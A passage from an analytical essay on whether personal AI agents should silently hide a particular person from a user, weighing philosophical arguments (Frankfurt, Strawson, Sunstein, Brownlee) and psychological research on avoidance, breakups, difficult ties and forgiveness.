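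In the second round, more than 80 percent of the activists asked rated filtering by chosen users as important for comments under their own posts. It came second in the final ranking for those comments, but only seventh for comments in general. For four of the five parts of the app where personal moderation mattered most to them, the activists' top priority was deciding what happens to the hate speech a filter catches. They wanted to choose whether to remove it, blur it, cover it with a warning or move it to a folder for later review. They ranked being able to reverse filtering decisions third for both kinds of comments.

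People with a strong claim to protection want to filter individuals, but they also want to be able to check what the filter has done. The 24 social media users whom Jhaver and colleagues interviewed were more cautious. Many resisted strict filters because they feared missing something relevant or wanted to hear other people out. None of this research suggests that people generally want what Ana has asked for, a filter that hides a person and keeps no record.

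### Filtering a hostile co-parent

The closest existing product to Ana's agent is probably BestInterest's app for separated parents, who often can't block each other because they share custody of a child. The app filters and "neutralizes" emotionally charged messages from the other parent before the user sees them. Only one parent has to sign up. The app also works on email, texts and messages from other co-parenting apps, and BestInterest promises never to tell the other parent what the user does in it.

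In its press release, *AI for Co-Parents Is Here*, the company says the BestInterest app filters out negative communication and keeps messages that focus on the child. McQuarrie (2025), in *BestInterest Supports Child-Focused Discussions & Conflict Reduction*, reports that users can also limit when notifications arrive, with exceptions for urgent messages and emergencies. If a father writes, "Late again, typical. She has a fever, and you need to get her at four, not five," the filter should remove the first sentence and keep the second. If it dropped the whole message, the child would suffer. These descriptions come from the company or repeat its claims, and no independent test of the filter's accuracy is known.

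Such an app also has to keep the original messages, because they may become evidence. The University of East Anglia's *Co-parenting Apps*, a guide for parents, explains that courts can order parents to use these apps. Most of the apps store messages in a form that neither parent can alter and record when a message was first seen. According to the Australian National University's *Post-Separation Parenting App Information*, separated parents, including those who are afraid of the other parent, often value being able to collect evidence this way. BestInterest advertises a "court-ready" store of communication for the same purpose.

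The rival app OurFamilyWizard has a feature called ToneMeter, which flags language that could inflame a conflict while the sender is still writing and suggests a different wording. The sender can accept or refuse the suggestion, and so knows what the other parent will read. With BestInterest's filter, a sender may not know that the recipient has read a milder version.

Co-parenting filters show that someone can have good reasons to filter a particular person without that person's consent, but they help Ana less than she might hope. The app is meant to remove hostility so that two people can keep dealing with each other, and the child's needs determine what must get through. Ben's messages are already civil, so a filter of this kind would remove nothing from them. Ana objects to them because they come from Ben.

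### The secretary who screens calls

Defenders of Ana's request can point out that secretaries have always screened callers. An executive tells her secretary not to put Ben through, and the secretary tells Ben that the executive is in a meeting. He may be annoyed, but few people would say he had a right to be connected. Lazar and colleagues themselves compare instructing an agent to training a new human assistant, and in Kapoor and colleagues' terms a secretary is a representative. If Ana may refuse Ben's calls, it is hard to see why she may not have a person or an agent refuse them for her. Defenders can also appeal to equality, since only a few people could ever afford a secretary and agents would give everyone else the same protection.

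The comparison works well for the right to refuse contact, but less well for the way Ana's agent would exercise it, partly because using the agent takes so little money or effort. The expense of a secretary's time and some embarrassment at telling another adult that you refuse to speak to Ben discourage people from refusing contact over trifles. job.blog's *School communication is too much, so my AI does it* (2026) describes an assistant, set up in about half an hour without any coding, that reads seven school WhatsApp groups and posts a short digest of whatever concerns the writer's daughter. Adding an instruction to leave out one tiresome parent would take seconds and cause no embarrassment.

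A secretary also covers only a few channels. Ben could still write to Ana at home, catch her in the corridor or ask a colleague to pass something on, so a hasty decision to refuse his calls would do limited damage. Ana's agent would cover all her accounts and remove mentions of Ben even from what other people tell her. He could still stop her in the corridor, but the agent would arrange her meetings to make that less likely.

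The most serious difference is that a competent secretary notices when circumstances change. If Ben rang five times in one morning, or had just become head of Ana's team, the secretary would tell her despite the standing instruction. Under Ana's current rules, the agent would keep hiding him, though the technology would let her set different ones. The school assistant keeps bringing up an overdue task until a parent marks it done, and DIY-MOD lets users set a filter to expire after a day or a week. Ana could tell her agent to ask her again in three months, or to let her know if Ben apologises or needs something that only she can provide.

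Either arrangement would preserve Ana's right to refuse contact, though she would occasionally see Ben mentioned. She has ruled out even those mentions, which fits poorly with the argument from attention. The argument holds that her ability to direct her attention in response to reasons deserves protection, but she has arranged for new reasons concerning Ben not to reach her. Defenders can answer that she did so knowingly, and that people are entitled to bind themselves, as someone does by deleting an ex's phone number. That answer is fair for the first few weeks, but it weakens the longer the instruction stays in force, because Ana knows less and less about the person she is refusing to hear from.

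## The views that set limits on shutting people out

Someone who thinks Ana is going too far might worry that she is harming herself, damaging something she shares with her colleagues and neighbours, or wronging Ben. These concerns rest on different premises, so a person could accept one and reject the others. The philosophers who developed the underlying arguments weren't writing about agents that hide people, so applying their work to Ana takes some extrapolation.

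### What Ana wants to want

Ana's instruction shows that she wants Ben out of sight, but not whether she is content with wanting that. Harry Frankfurt (1971) argued in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* that this difference is central to being a person. Many animals have first-order desires, which are desires to do or not to do something. People also have second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire. Ana may wish, for example, that she didn't want to avoid Ben.

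Frankfurt defines a person's will as the desire that actually moves them to act. Someone who wants a particular desire to be their will has a second-order volition. Course notes from Pomona College discuss his example of an addict who craves a drug and wishes he didn't. When the addict takes the drug, he gets what he craves, yet he can meaningfully say that a force other than his own made him take it. On Frankfurt's account, his will isn't free because it isn't the will he wants to have.

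Ana could be in a similar position. She wants Ben gone today, but she may also want to be someone who can sit down with him and finish the budget. Without an agent, she would have to choose between those desires every time he wrote to her, and on some mornings she would act on the one she prefers to have. An agent that simply obeys a standing instruction keeps acting on whichever desire was stronger on the day she gave it, so it may be helping her act against the desire she prefers.

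Whether this argument applies to Ana depends on what her second-order desire is. Frankfurt also imagines a doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving to understand his patients, but doesn't want to take the drug and makes sure he can't. He has a second-order desire without a second-order volition. Ana might likewise wish she felt more warmly towards Ben without wanting to have lunch with him. In that case, hiding him doesn't frustrate any desire she wants to act on. Her second-order volition might even favour the filter. If she keeps reading Ben's posts to feed her anger and hates doing it, she would be using the filter the way an addict locks the drug away.

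Even if Ana sincerely wants to work with Ben, she may find after a year of not seeing him that she no longer knows how. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2014), Shannon Vallor starts from how automation devalued the skills of machinists and artisans, and suggests that communications technology could cause people to lose moral skills. She considers these skills essential to good character and to practical wisdom, roughly the ability to judge well how to act. Her examples are automated weapons, new media and social robots.

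For Ana, the skills might include reading a curt message charitably and disagreeing with someone she dislikes without making it personal. People presumably learn these skills by dealing with difficult people, and Ben is probably the most difficult person she deals with regularly. If she lost the skills, she would also handle her next quarrel worse, and it might be with someone she needs to keep hearing from.

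Vallor offers this as a hypothesis. She thinks the same technologies could also improve people's moral skills, although market and cultural forces don't currently encourage that. In *AI and the Automation of Wisdom*, she argues that the only acceptable use of AI is to support people's own moral and intellectual improvement. By that demanding standard, Ana's agent might hold back her angry reply until she had reread it, or help her prepare for an awkward meeting with Ben, but it shouldn't prevent the meeting.

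Hovd (2023) disputes Vallor's account in *Tools of war and virtue*. He argues that technology is more likely to cause ethical deskilling by changing what institutions can do than by stopping individuals from developing the right traits. If that holds for offices, the team might lose more than the user, because a manager who never notices that Ana has stopped dealing with Ben won't know to help them sort it out.

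The main objection to these views is that they give other people grounds to overrule Ana. A manager who finds her quarrel with Ben inconvenient, or a company that would rather not offer the feature, can say that she really wants to get on with him, whatever she asks for. Ana would struggle to prove them wrong, since Frankfurt allows that people can be mistaken about their own desires.

A second-order desire isn't always the better guide, either. The Pomona College notes ask students to think of someone who would be freer if they acted on a first-order desire instead. One candidate is a woman who was taught as a child that she must get along with everyone and now has a colleague who belittles her. Her wish to be more accommodating may come from her upbringing, while her wish to be rid of him may come from good judgement. The notes also ask why the analysis should stop at the second order.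 Ana might want to be forgiving and also wish that she cared less about being forgiving, and it isn't clear which desire should count.

The reply is a strong argument against refusing Ana's request for her own good, but a much weaker one against only asking her whether she will still want this in three months, because asking leaves the decision with her.

### A world in common

Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, is concerned with what citizens need from each other, which may differ from what is good for any one of them. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Internet*, he argues that a healthy democracy requires free speech, but also "unchosen serendipitous, sometimes disliked encounters" with a range of ideas and some shared experience of what is being communicated. His book *#Republic* argues that curated social media feeds make common ground harder to find, according to Harvard Law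 School's interview with him.

*Unchosen Listening* (2025), a law review commentary, argues that what people hear becomes more uniform as they choose it more finely, for example by picking particular statements from a source instead of the whole source. Ana's filter is fine-grained in an unusual way because it selects by person. She can still hear every opinion Ben holds if someone else expresses it. Ten other colleagues can tell her if the deadline moves, but if only Ben thinks the budget is wrong, she won't hear the objection.

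Agents could also leave people without a common record of events. In a Scientific American opinion piece, *AI Will Turn Our Lives into The Truman Show*, the biologists Carl Bergstrom and C. Brandon Ogbunu predict that personal AI agents will put each user in a private bubble. They imagine a college football fan whose articles and podcasts exist for that fan alone, so that even supporters of the same team no longer share an understanding of the sport. They fear the same thing will happen in politics and make collective decisions impossible. Hiding one colleague is a much smaller matter, but if Ana's agent cuts Ben's remarks from her meeting notes, she may later tell the team that nobody objected to the budget, when everyone else remembers that Ben did.

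People often call such a situation an echo chamber. Nguyen argues in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* that people who use the term conflate two different things. An epistemic bubble is a network that gives people inadequate coverage because relevant voices are missing, perhaps by accident. Nguyen imagines relying for news on friends who are all professors of aesthetics. They are all reliable and tell him about new art, but he doesn't learn that his country is sliding into fascism. An echo chamber is a community whose members trust each other far more than they trust outsiders, because their shared beliefs include reasons to distrust outsiders.

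Exposure to missing evidence can burst a bubble, because the people in it haven't been hearing the voices that were left out. The same exposure may reinforce an echo chamber, whose members may hear outsiders but dismiss them, since they already have an explanation for why outsiders disagree.

Person-level filtering tends to produce a bubble. Ana's agent leaves Ben out without telling her that he is unreliable. She is in a bubble only if her coverage becomes inadequate, so hiding his reports on the building's finances might create one, but hiding his holiday photos wouldn't.

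But this bubble could be unusually durable. Nguyen considers bubbles fragile because the missing people may still get through, and the listener has no prior reason to disbelieve them. Ana's agent also removes the forwarded messages and passing mentions that might bring Ben to her attention by accident, and since she resents him, she may not believe whatever does get through. Nguyen also draws on work by Boaz Miller and Isaac Record, who argue that people can't easily compensate for a filter they can't inspect. Ana chose this filter, but she has asked not to see what it hides.

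An echo chamber in Nguyen's sense requires a community with shared beliefs, so one person's grudge doesn't qualify. It could grow into one if several colleagues hid Ben and kept telling each other that he couldn't be trusted. Nguyen notes that a community can leave voices out and discredit them at the same time. An agent could help discredit Ben by the way it describes its work. A note that it had hidden three "hostile" messages from him would give Ana another reason to distrust him.

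Ana could also become too sure that she is right. Nguyen describes someone who chooses advisers because they favour the Paleo diet, and shows why their agreement is then weak evidence for the diet. If Ana's agent also hid the people who defend Ben, everyone she heard from would agree with her about him. She might forget that she had selected them for agreeing, or never know that they had been selected, if the agent had inferred whom to hide.

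People usually answer concerns about a shared world by saying that nobody has a public duty to pay attention to any particular person. Sunstein argues for variety and some shared experience, and Ana could have plenty of both without Ben. Even people who worry about personalised AI may accept this. Joshi (2024), in *For Personalized AI, How Agreeable Is Too Agreeable?*, warns that agreeable assistants could isolate each user in a "filter bubble of one", but concludes that users must ultimately decide how much challenge they want. She argues that companies have little commercial reason to offer challenge and that governments would interfere with free speech if they required it.

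Some critics also doubt Sunstein's diagnosis. A response in Boston Review argues that he exaggerates, because people share experiences in everyday life as well as through the mass media, and those everyday shared experiences may even be growing. *Pointing at the Wrong Villain*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, argues that his assumptions about ideal discourse lead him to blame echo chambers when he should look elsewhere.

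The point about everyday life is reassuring about newspapers and feeds, but less so about Ana's agent, which filters her everyday life too. The claim that she owes nobody her attention is also weaker in smaller groups. A country can easily do without her attention to Ben. In a team of twelve, her filter affects only one of 66 pairs of colleagues, but the team exists partly to pool what its members know, and she agreed to join it. She therefore owes her colleagues some attention to Ben's work, even if she doesn't have to socialize with him.

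### Resenting Ben and managing him

So far Ben has appeared only as an influence on Ana or a source of information for her. P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) suggests a way she might wrong him. Strawson wanted to know whether people could still hold each other responsible if determinism were true, so he examined what resentment is.

Strawson begins with how much people care about others' attitudes towards them. If Ben treads on Ana's hand, it may hurt just as much whether he does it by accident or out of contempt, but she will resent it far more if he does it out of contempt. Resentment, gratitude and forgiveness belong to what Strawson calls the participant attitude, which people take towards those they have a relationship with and expect some goodwill from.

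Strawson contrasts this with the objective attitude, which means seeing another person as someone to be "managed or handled or cured or trained". People tend to take it towards very young children, or adults whose severe delusions rule out an ordinary relationship. But they can also take it towards a normal adult, as a refuge from "the strains of involvement". He observes that if you see someone in a wholly objective way, you can fight him and even negotiate with him, but you can't quarrel or reason with him.

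On this account, Ana shows Ben a kind of respect by resenting him, because she treats him as someone who should have behaved better and can answer for what he did. Strawson argues that even when we withdraw some goodwill from people we blame, we do so because we still regard them as members of the moral community.

Resentment can also end in forgiveness. The offender admits that his attitude deserved resentment and gives up that attitude, and the injured person accepts this and stops resenting him. Under Ana's instructions, Ben may not know that he has anything to apologise for, and if he apologised by email, she wouldn't see it. Her agent sorts his messages, perhaps answers them politely, and keeps him out of her meetings, which comes close to treating him as something to be managed.

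Strawson's lecture doesn't support an objection to avoidance as such. He lists avoiding a person as one form the objective attitude can take, but adds that people can also avoid someone without taking that attitude. He also accepts that when involvement becomes too much of a strain, people have to do something else, such as end the relationship. If Ana told Ben that she didn't want to hear from him except about work, she would be treating him as someone who could understand her reasons and dispute them. Strawson's argument therefore counts against the secrecy and the handling of Ben more than against Ana's refusal to listen.

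Ana could answer that she still resents Ben, and that nobody with a wholly objective attitude could resent him. Strawson allows that a person can hold both attitudes at once, in some tension, and this seems to describe Ana fairly well. She sees Ben as a person who let her down, but has told her agent to treat him as a nuisance.

### What a need for company can demand

Ben might also have a claim based on what people need from each other. In *Freedom of Association*, Kimberley Brownlee (2014) rejects Mill's right to choose one's company, which the permissive view relies on. She argues that we have at most a conditional permission not to associate with others, because people have rights to social contact. Those who depend completely on others, such as young children, have a right to close companions. Everyone else has a right to adequate opportunities to form relationships. Brownlee illustrates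 the point by asking, "What if everyone chose not to associate with this person?"

In *A Human Right against Social Deprivation*, Brownlee argues that people don't lose this right by behaving badly. She compares it to the right to a fair trial, which applies only to people accused of wrongdoing. On her view, nothing Ben did to Ana would justify leaving him without any supportive company. She also suggests that marked silence and a refusal to recognise someone as a person can be degrading.

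Sometimes the need creates a duty for a particular person. Brownlee imagines a friendly boy, Kevin, whose parents are always working. He follows around his grumpy retired neighbour, Mr Gustafson. Although Kevin has a family and could follow other neighbours, Brownlee thinks Mr Gustafson has some duty to put up with him, because Mr Gustafson is close by, knows about Kevin's situation and would not be greatly burdened.

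The reply is that a need for company isn't a claim on a particular person, and Brownlee largely agrees. She concludes that we have a duty to associate with someone only if that person has a special claim on us or nobody else can meet the need. This rule fits a little awkwardly with the case of Kevin. Ben is an adult with ten other colleagues, and nothing suggests that he lacks friends. Brownlee's analysis concerns family, friends and acquaintances, and she leaves open whether it extends to groups with a further purpose, such as unions and clubs, so applying it to a work team would need a separate argument.

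Whether Ana may hide Ben therefore depends partly on what other people do. She probably may if she is the only one hiding him, but she might not if everyone else in his life had already shut him out. She can't easily check this when agents remove people silently, because she can't see whether her colleagues' agents are hiding him too.

Even if Ana wronged Ben, others might not be entitled to stop her. People may have a right not to be interfered with when they wrongly refuse someone's company, as they do when they say offensive things. Brownlee finds such a right intuitively compelling but argues that it is much narrower than liberals tend to assume.

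None of this answers Strawson's point, because Ben could have a full social life and still object to a colleague secretly having software handle him.

### Where these views come apart

Suppose hiding Ben for six months would let Ana calm down and then work with him again. Someone concerned only with her longer-term good would tell her to do it. That reason wouldn't persuade someone concerned about Ben, because a benefit to Ana doesn't address a complaint he has against her. A person with this concern would probably want Ana to tell Ben first.

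If Ben found out and sincerely said he didn't mind, most of his complaint would disappear, but Ana might still be losing the ability to work with difficult people, and her meeting notes would still be wrong. If Ben only repeated what others had already said, the team would lose little if Ana ignored him, but Strawson's argument would still apply because Ben could still answer for his conduct. The concern about a shared world is strongest when Ben is the only dissenter, even if he and Ana would both be happier never speaking again.

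These differences affect which filters each side could accept. To protect Ana, the filter might expire after a few months or ask her to confirm the instruction. To protect the team, it would have to let through whatever the others need her to know, even if she didn't want to see it. Neither change would give Ben a way to learn where he stands and answer for himself, which Strawson's argument seems to require.

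These views and the permissive one disagree over four questions:

1. **Does not seeing a resented person make the user better off?** This is a question of fact, and the case for limiting Ana for her own good depends heavily on it. Defenders of the permissive view can leave it open, because they think she may make choices that are bad for her.
2. **Does hiding individuals divide groups and publics?** This is also mainly a question of fact, and the answer may differ between a team of twelve and a country. If the harm arises only when many people do it, there is a further question about what any one of them must do.
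3. **What does removal do to the excluded person, and what does the user owe that person?** Evidence can show how much exclusion hurts and whether people notice it. It can't settle whether Ana owes Ben a hearing, an explanation or only an answer about work.
4. **What should an agent do when a user asks it to hide someone?** This is mostly a question of principle. On the permissive view, an agent may do for Ana whatever she may do for herself. Others would have it question her, keep certain messages visible or refuse to deceive Ben, and they need to explain what entitles an agent, or the company behind it, to set those terms.

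## Whether not seeing a resented person makes the user better off

Ana will probably feel better on the day her agent starts hiding Ben. It is much less clear how she will feel a year later, while still sharing a team and a building with him. Psychologists' findings on coping, breakups, difficult relationships and forgiveness can seem to contradict each other, partly because people who stay away from someone may be doing quite different things.

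### Avoiding a problem, removing a trigger, leaving someone harmful

If Ana hides Ben and changes nothing else, she is using avoidance coping. Their quarrel stays unsettled, and they put off anything they need to agree on about the budget.

She could also use the filter to remove a trigger while she deals with the problem. She might hide Ben's holiday photos and lunch invitations, ask her manager to move budget questions into a shared document, and use the calmer weeks to work out what she wants to say to him.

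Ending contact with someone harmful is a different case, because the problem is that person's behaviour. A woman who leaves a partner who belittles her escapes most of that treatment.

| What the user is doing | Likely result after a week | Likely result after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance coping | Relief | The resentment remains, and neglected work and awkward meetings have added new problems |
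| Removing a trigger while dealing with the problem | Some relief, and some discomfort from working on the quarrel | Less resentment, and little need for the filter |
| Ending contact with someone harmful | Relief, often mixed with grief or doubt | A lasting improvement, because the harm has stopped |

Ana can't end contact with Ben by filtering him, since he will still be in the room on Monday, and he isn't doing her much harm now. So her filter either helps her avoid the quarrel or gives her time to deal with it. She may not know which, because both bring relief in the first week. For the same reason, a company would learn very little about whether such a feature was good for users by measuring their satisfaction after a few days.

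### What avoidance seems to cost

*Stress Generation, Avoidance Coping, and Depressive Symptoms* (Holahan, Moos and colleagues, 2005) provides some of the most relevant long-term evidence. The researchers assessed 1,211 people in late middle age three times over ten years. People who relied more on avoidance at the start had more stress four years later, both from lasting difficulties and from sudden events. These stressors linked the early avoidance to depressive symptoms at ten years, even after the researchers accounted for how depressed people had been at the start.

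The theory is that people who avoid problems end up with more of them. For example, Ana's agent might hide an email from Ben asking about the budget. If Ben asks again and then copies in their manager, Ana has to explain to the manager why she ignored Ben, which is a worse problem than the email was.

However, Holahan and colleagues didn't assign people to avoid things, so some lasting difference between people, such as personality, could explain both the avoidance and the later trouble. They also studied avoidance as a general way of coping. Someone who avoids bills, doctors and arguments is likely to run into more difficulty than someone who hides one colleague but faces most things.

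Two other studies have similar findings and similar weaknesses. Woodhead, Cronkite and colleagues (2014), in *Coping Strategies Predictive of Adverse Outcomes among Community Adults*, surveyed 651 adults, and 521 of them again 13 years later. Those who had used more avoidance reported more drinking problems and suicidal thoughts. But some people drink to avoid their problems, so the measures of avoidance and drinking may partly overlap.

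*Job stress and depression among Malaysian anti-drug professionals* (2022) is closer to Ana's case because it concerns the workplace. Among 3,356 people, the link between job stress and depression was stronger for those who coped by avoidance. But accounting for this difference only increased the variation in depression explained by the statistical model from 43 to 44 percent.

Clinical psychologists have stronger evidence because they can run experiments. In exposure-based treatment, people deliberately and repeatedly face what they fear, usually in steps. A man who is afraid of dogs might start with photographs, then stand across a park from a dog, and eventually stroke one. The idea is that whenever he crosses the road to avoid a dog, the relief rewards him for crossing, and he never learns that the dog would have ignored him. If he stays, he learns that the bite he expects doesn't come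 and that he can bear being afraid.

Randomised trials have repeatedly found that exposure reduces phobias and other anxiety disorders much more than leaving people on a waiting list. Therapists also try to help patients gradually stop using "safety behaviours", precautions that get them through a frightening situation but keep them from learning from it. If resentment worked like fear, Ana's agent would be an unusually thorough safety behaviour.

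### Why resentment may not work like fear

But fear usually involves a prediction that experience can disprove, for example that a dog will bite, whereas resentment rests mostly on a judgement about a past event. If Ana believes that Ben broke a confidence, she won't learn otherwise by sitting through twenty budget meetings with him.

Contact could even make her angrier, because someone who already resents a colleague can read contempt into a one-line email. Experiments on anger generally find that people who keep going over a provocation stay angry longer than people who think about something else. This counts in favour of the filter, at least for the first days or weeks.

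Exposure therapy is also planned. The patient agrees to each step, and the therapist makes sure that the encounter lasts long enough for the patient to learn from it. Ana would come across Ben's name in her inbox without either of these conditions, so the therapy's success doesn't show that she would benefit from leaving her inbox unfiltered.

Still, some of what Ana feels is probably fear. She may dread an awkward silence in the lift, or expect Ben to be cold to her in front of the others. Meeting him could correct those expectations, but not if her agent keeps them apart. So the research on exposure probably applies to her dread of meeting Ben but not to her grievance against him. That would be a reason to let the agent hide his social media posts but not rearrange her meetings.

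### Distance from a former partner

Most of the evidence that distance helps comes from research on breakups. *Facebook Surveillance of Former Romantic Partners* (Marshall, 2012) cites a 2005 study by Sbarra and Emery in which people who stayed in touch with an ex felt more sadness and more love for that person. Marshall asked whether seeing an ex on Facebook also mattered.

Marshall surveyed 464 people online, 84 percent of them women and most of them American, with an average age of 21. Each recalled a distressing breakup and reported whether they still had offline contact with the ex, whether the two were still Facebook friends, and how often they looked at the ex's page and list of friends. They also rated their current feelings. Marshall adjusted for their personality, the length of the relationship, how upset they had been at the time and several other differences.

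The table gives her results as standardised coefficients. A coefficient of 0.39 means that, other things being equal, people who scored one standard deviation higher on the behaviour scored 0.39 standard deviations higher on the outcome. The figures for offline contact come from the stage of the analysis before she added the two Facebook measures.

| Outcome | Offline contact | Still Facebook friends | Looking at the ex's page |
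|---|---|---|---|
| Current distress | 0.21 | −0.05 (not significant) | 0.39 |
| Longing for the ex | 0.19 | −0.10 | 0.47 |
| Sexual desire for the ex | 0.18 | −0.10 | 0.36 |
| Negative feelings towards the ex | −0.04 (not significant) | −0.11 | 0.16 |
| Personal growth | −0.06 (not significant) | −0.12 | −0.12 |

People who often checked on an ex were more distressed and missed the ex more. Marshall concludes that avoiding an ex online and offline may be the best way to get over a breakup, but she acknowledges that the causation could run the other way, since people who aren't over someone are more likely to look them up.

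Ana is angry, so the most relevant outcome for her is negative feelings, which covered anger, hate, betrayal and frustration as well as hurt and sadness. The evidence that distance reduces these feelings is weak. Offline contact had no detectable link with them, and people who were still Facebook friends with the ex had slightly fewer of them. The two Facebook measures together explained an extra 15 percent of the variation in longing but only an extra 2 percent of the variation in negative feelings. Distance may help people who miss someone more than it helps people who are angry with someone.

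Marshall had expected people who remained Facebook friends with an ex to be worse off. She suggests that an ex's dull status updates may reduce any remaining attraction, while an ex who has vanished keeps an "alluring mystique". A grudge might fade in a similar way. Ben's messages about the printer could gradually remind Ana that he is an ordinary colleague, whereas if she never saw them, she would be left with her memory of the quarrel. Both this and Marshall's explanation are speculative. In Marshall's data, the lower longing among Facebook friends appears only after she adjusts for how often people looked at the ex's page. Without that and her other adjustments, those who had stayed friends longed for the ex slightly more.

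Marshall's strongest results also concern people who went looking for an ex. A filter would help them only if it were hard to switch off. Ana mostly comes across Ben without wanting to, and the interviews by Pinter and colleagues are more informative about that. Their 19 participants described upsetting encounters between six days and five years after the breakup. Ten had been upset by old posts that resurfaced, and eleven by something in a shared space. One man, who was getting divorced, was shown an old message in which his wife called him the best husband ever. Another saw his ex comment on a mutual friend's picture and was upset just to see him there, whatever the comment said.

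These accounts show that unwanted reminders can hurt for years, which is a reason to remove them. But because the researchers recruited only people who had been upset, the accounts can't show how common such reminders are or whether people who avoid them recover faster.

They also suggest that filtering can backfire when it fails. Several participants had deleted old posts and adjusted their settings, and some of them blamed themselves when a reminder still got through. One woman who considered herself tech-savvy said it "felt like a failure on my part". If Ana came to rely on never seeing Ben, the occasional message that slipped past her agent might bother her more than his regular messages do now.

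Only four of the 19 had unfriended or blocked an ex, and seven were still Facebook friends with theirs. Some hoped to be real friends again one day. One man learned during the interview that he could remove his ex-wife from the resurfaced posts, but he wasn't sure he wanted to, because she had been part of his life for 13 years. "What else am I losing?" he asked. *Reminiscence through the Lens of Social Media* (2016) describes people struggling with a breakup who didn't want reminders at the time but thought they might see the relationship differently later. A filter that expired after a few months would suit them better than a permanent one.

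### Difficult people and health

*Negative social ties as emerging risk factors for accelerated aging* (Lee, Ciciurkaite and colleagues, February 2026) reported that people with more difficult relationships seem to age faster. The sociologists asked adults in Indiana about the people in their close networks and counted someone as a "hassler" if the participant said that person often hassled them, caused them problems or made life difficult. They also took saliva samples from 2,345 participants and estimated their biological age with epigenetic clocks, which use chemical marks on DNA to estimate how far or how fast a body has aged.

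About 29 percent of people had at least one hassler. Participants described 11.3 percent of their coworkers as hasslers, compared with 6.5 percent of neighbours and 3.5 percent of friends. The researchers note that hasslers are more common where people have to deal with each other.

Each additional hassler was associated with a 1.5 percent faster pace of ageing on one clock and about nine months of extra biological age on another. These associations are roughly 13 to 17 percent as large as the difference between smokers and nonsmokers. The link with mental health was stronger, with each additional hassler associated with depression that was 0.28 standard deviations more severe and anxiety that was 0.25 more severe. Hasslers who were neither partners nor relatives, which would include Ben, were clearly associated with only one of the two clocks. People with at least one such hassler were about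 ten months older on that clock.

The researchers caution against reading any of this as cause and effect. A published reply, *Do negative social ties accelerate aging in adults* (Zhang, 2026), explains why. People in pain or failing health may become harder to get along with, or may take ordinary remarks badly. An anxious person may both see more hostility in others and have a more stressed body.

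Lee and colleagues had tried to deal with such explanations. The association shrank but remained when they adjusted for smoking, earlier illness and childhood adversity. In a follow-up, people with more hasslers also reported worse health than their earlier health would have predicted. Zhang replies that the follow-up was short and used people's own ratings of their health, not the clocks. Lee and colleagues also calculated that an unmeasured trait could fully account for the result only if it correlated at nearly 0.2 with both hasslers and ageing. Almost none of the traits they had measured reached that level, but 0.2 isn't an especially high correlation for something like neuroticism, the tendency towards negative emotions, which Zhang suggests as an explanation.

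Other research on epigenetic clocks is less consistent. *Social Connection and Epigenetic Aging* (2026) found a link between poor relationships and faster ageing on only one of five clocks. The link with social isolation was more consistent, and isolated people were 0.62 years older on one clock and 0.79 years older on another. *Psychological adversities and epigenetic ageing in midlife and older age* (2026), a systematic review, describes seven studies that tested for a link between stress and ageing on a clock called PhenoAge. Only two found one. On an older clock, two studies linked more stress to slower ageing.

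Difficult people are plausibly bad for one's health, but the evidence on ageing is limited. Losing touch with one colleague wouldn't make Ana socially isolated. But if her agent also hid people who were friendly with Ben, she could lose company that was good for her.

Another problem with using this research to defend Ana's filter is that Lee and colleagues measured whether someone made life difficult, and hiding such a person may not remove the difficulty. If a colleague is always late with figures that Ana needs, she will still be waiting for them after her agent has hidden his excuses. Ben may not even count as a hassler, since his messages are civil and what bothers Ana is mostly her own feeling about him.

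### Working on the resentment

If the feeling is the problem, Ana could try to change it. Ho, Worthington and colleagues (2024), in *International REACH forgiveness intervention*, tested a workbook that people complete by themselves in two to three hours. REACH stands for the five steps of the method:

- **Recall** the hurt.
- **Empathise** with the person who caused it.
- Give forgiveness as an **altruistic** gift, which the offender may not deserve.
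- **Commit** to the forgiveness.
- **Hold** onto it when the anger returns.

The trial included 4,598 adults in Colombia, Hong Kong, Indonesia, South Africa and Ukraine. Each thought of someone who had deeply hurt or offended them. In an earlier pilot, people most often named a friend, followed by a romantic partner or spouse. The researchers randomly assigned participants to receive the workbook immediately or after two weeks, then compared the groups just before the second group received it.

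People who received the workbook scored 0.53 standard deviations lower on unforgiveness than those still waiting for it. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the workbook group was less unforgiving than about 70 percent of those still waiting. Depression was 0.22 standard deviations lower and anxiety 0.21 lower. These effects are smaller but still useful for an exercise that takes an afternoon and doesn't require a therapist. Two weeks later, the improvement in unforgiveness had fully lasted, and depression and anxiety had fallen further.

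This is much better evidence than any available for hiding people, because random assignment makes it reasonable to conclude that the workbook caused the change. But participants knew whether they had received the workbook and rated their own feelings, so some may have reported the improvement they thought the researchers wanted. The comparison group waited instead of doing another activity that took as long. About three-quarters of participants were religious, which may have made them more open to forgiving. The follow-up lasted about a month, so it didn't measure how people felt after a year.

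The group still waiting also became less unforgiving, by 0.16 standard deviations in two weeks. Resentment may fade by itself, or people may feel better after describing it in a survey. If Ana hid Ben and resented him less a month later, she couldn't conclude that the filter was the cause.

Ho and colleagues measured unforgiveness with a questionnaire that includes questions about wanting to avoid the offender. By that measure, Ana's instruction to her agent is a sign that she hasn't forgiven Ben. If the workbook helped her forgive him, she might no longer want the filter.

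Ana may not want to forgive Ben, who hasn't apologised, and she could reasonably object to a method that leaves all the work to the person who was hurt. The workbook is meant for people who would like to forgive, so a manager who told Ana to complete it shouldn't expect the same results. If she does want to forgive Ben, she could complete the exercises while still filtering him, since she wouldn't need to speak to him, and a few weeks without his messages might make it easier to try. No known trial has tested the combination or compared forgiving someone with hiding them.

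### The cost of not knowing

Ana could also be worse off without feeling it, because of something she didn't find out.

Heung and colleagues interviewed 23 disabled social media users about abuse. All of them had blocked people who harassed them, and one called blocking "the best option for your own health". But several found that after blocking someone, they couldn't see what that person was saying about them. Content creators in particular wanted to know when someone was spreading rumours on their own pages, where followers would read them.

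The researchers showed participants different ways of presenting hateful comments, and most preferred a warning that covered the comment and let them decide whether to read it. Some liked warnings that named the type of abuse, because they could learn what was going on without feeling attacked. Others found even these warnings too upsetting on a bad day.

Most participants disliked the version in which AI rewrote the comment more politely. They found it false or patronising, and pointed out that everyone else would still see the original. The second objection also applies to having Ana's agent pass on Ben's news without his name, because she might be the only person in a discussion who had read a different version. The comparison is imperfect, because leaving out a colleague's name distorts a message less than turning an insult into a polite remark.

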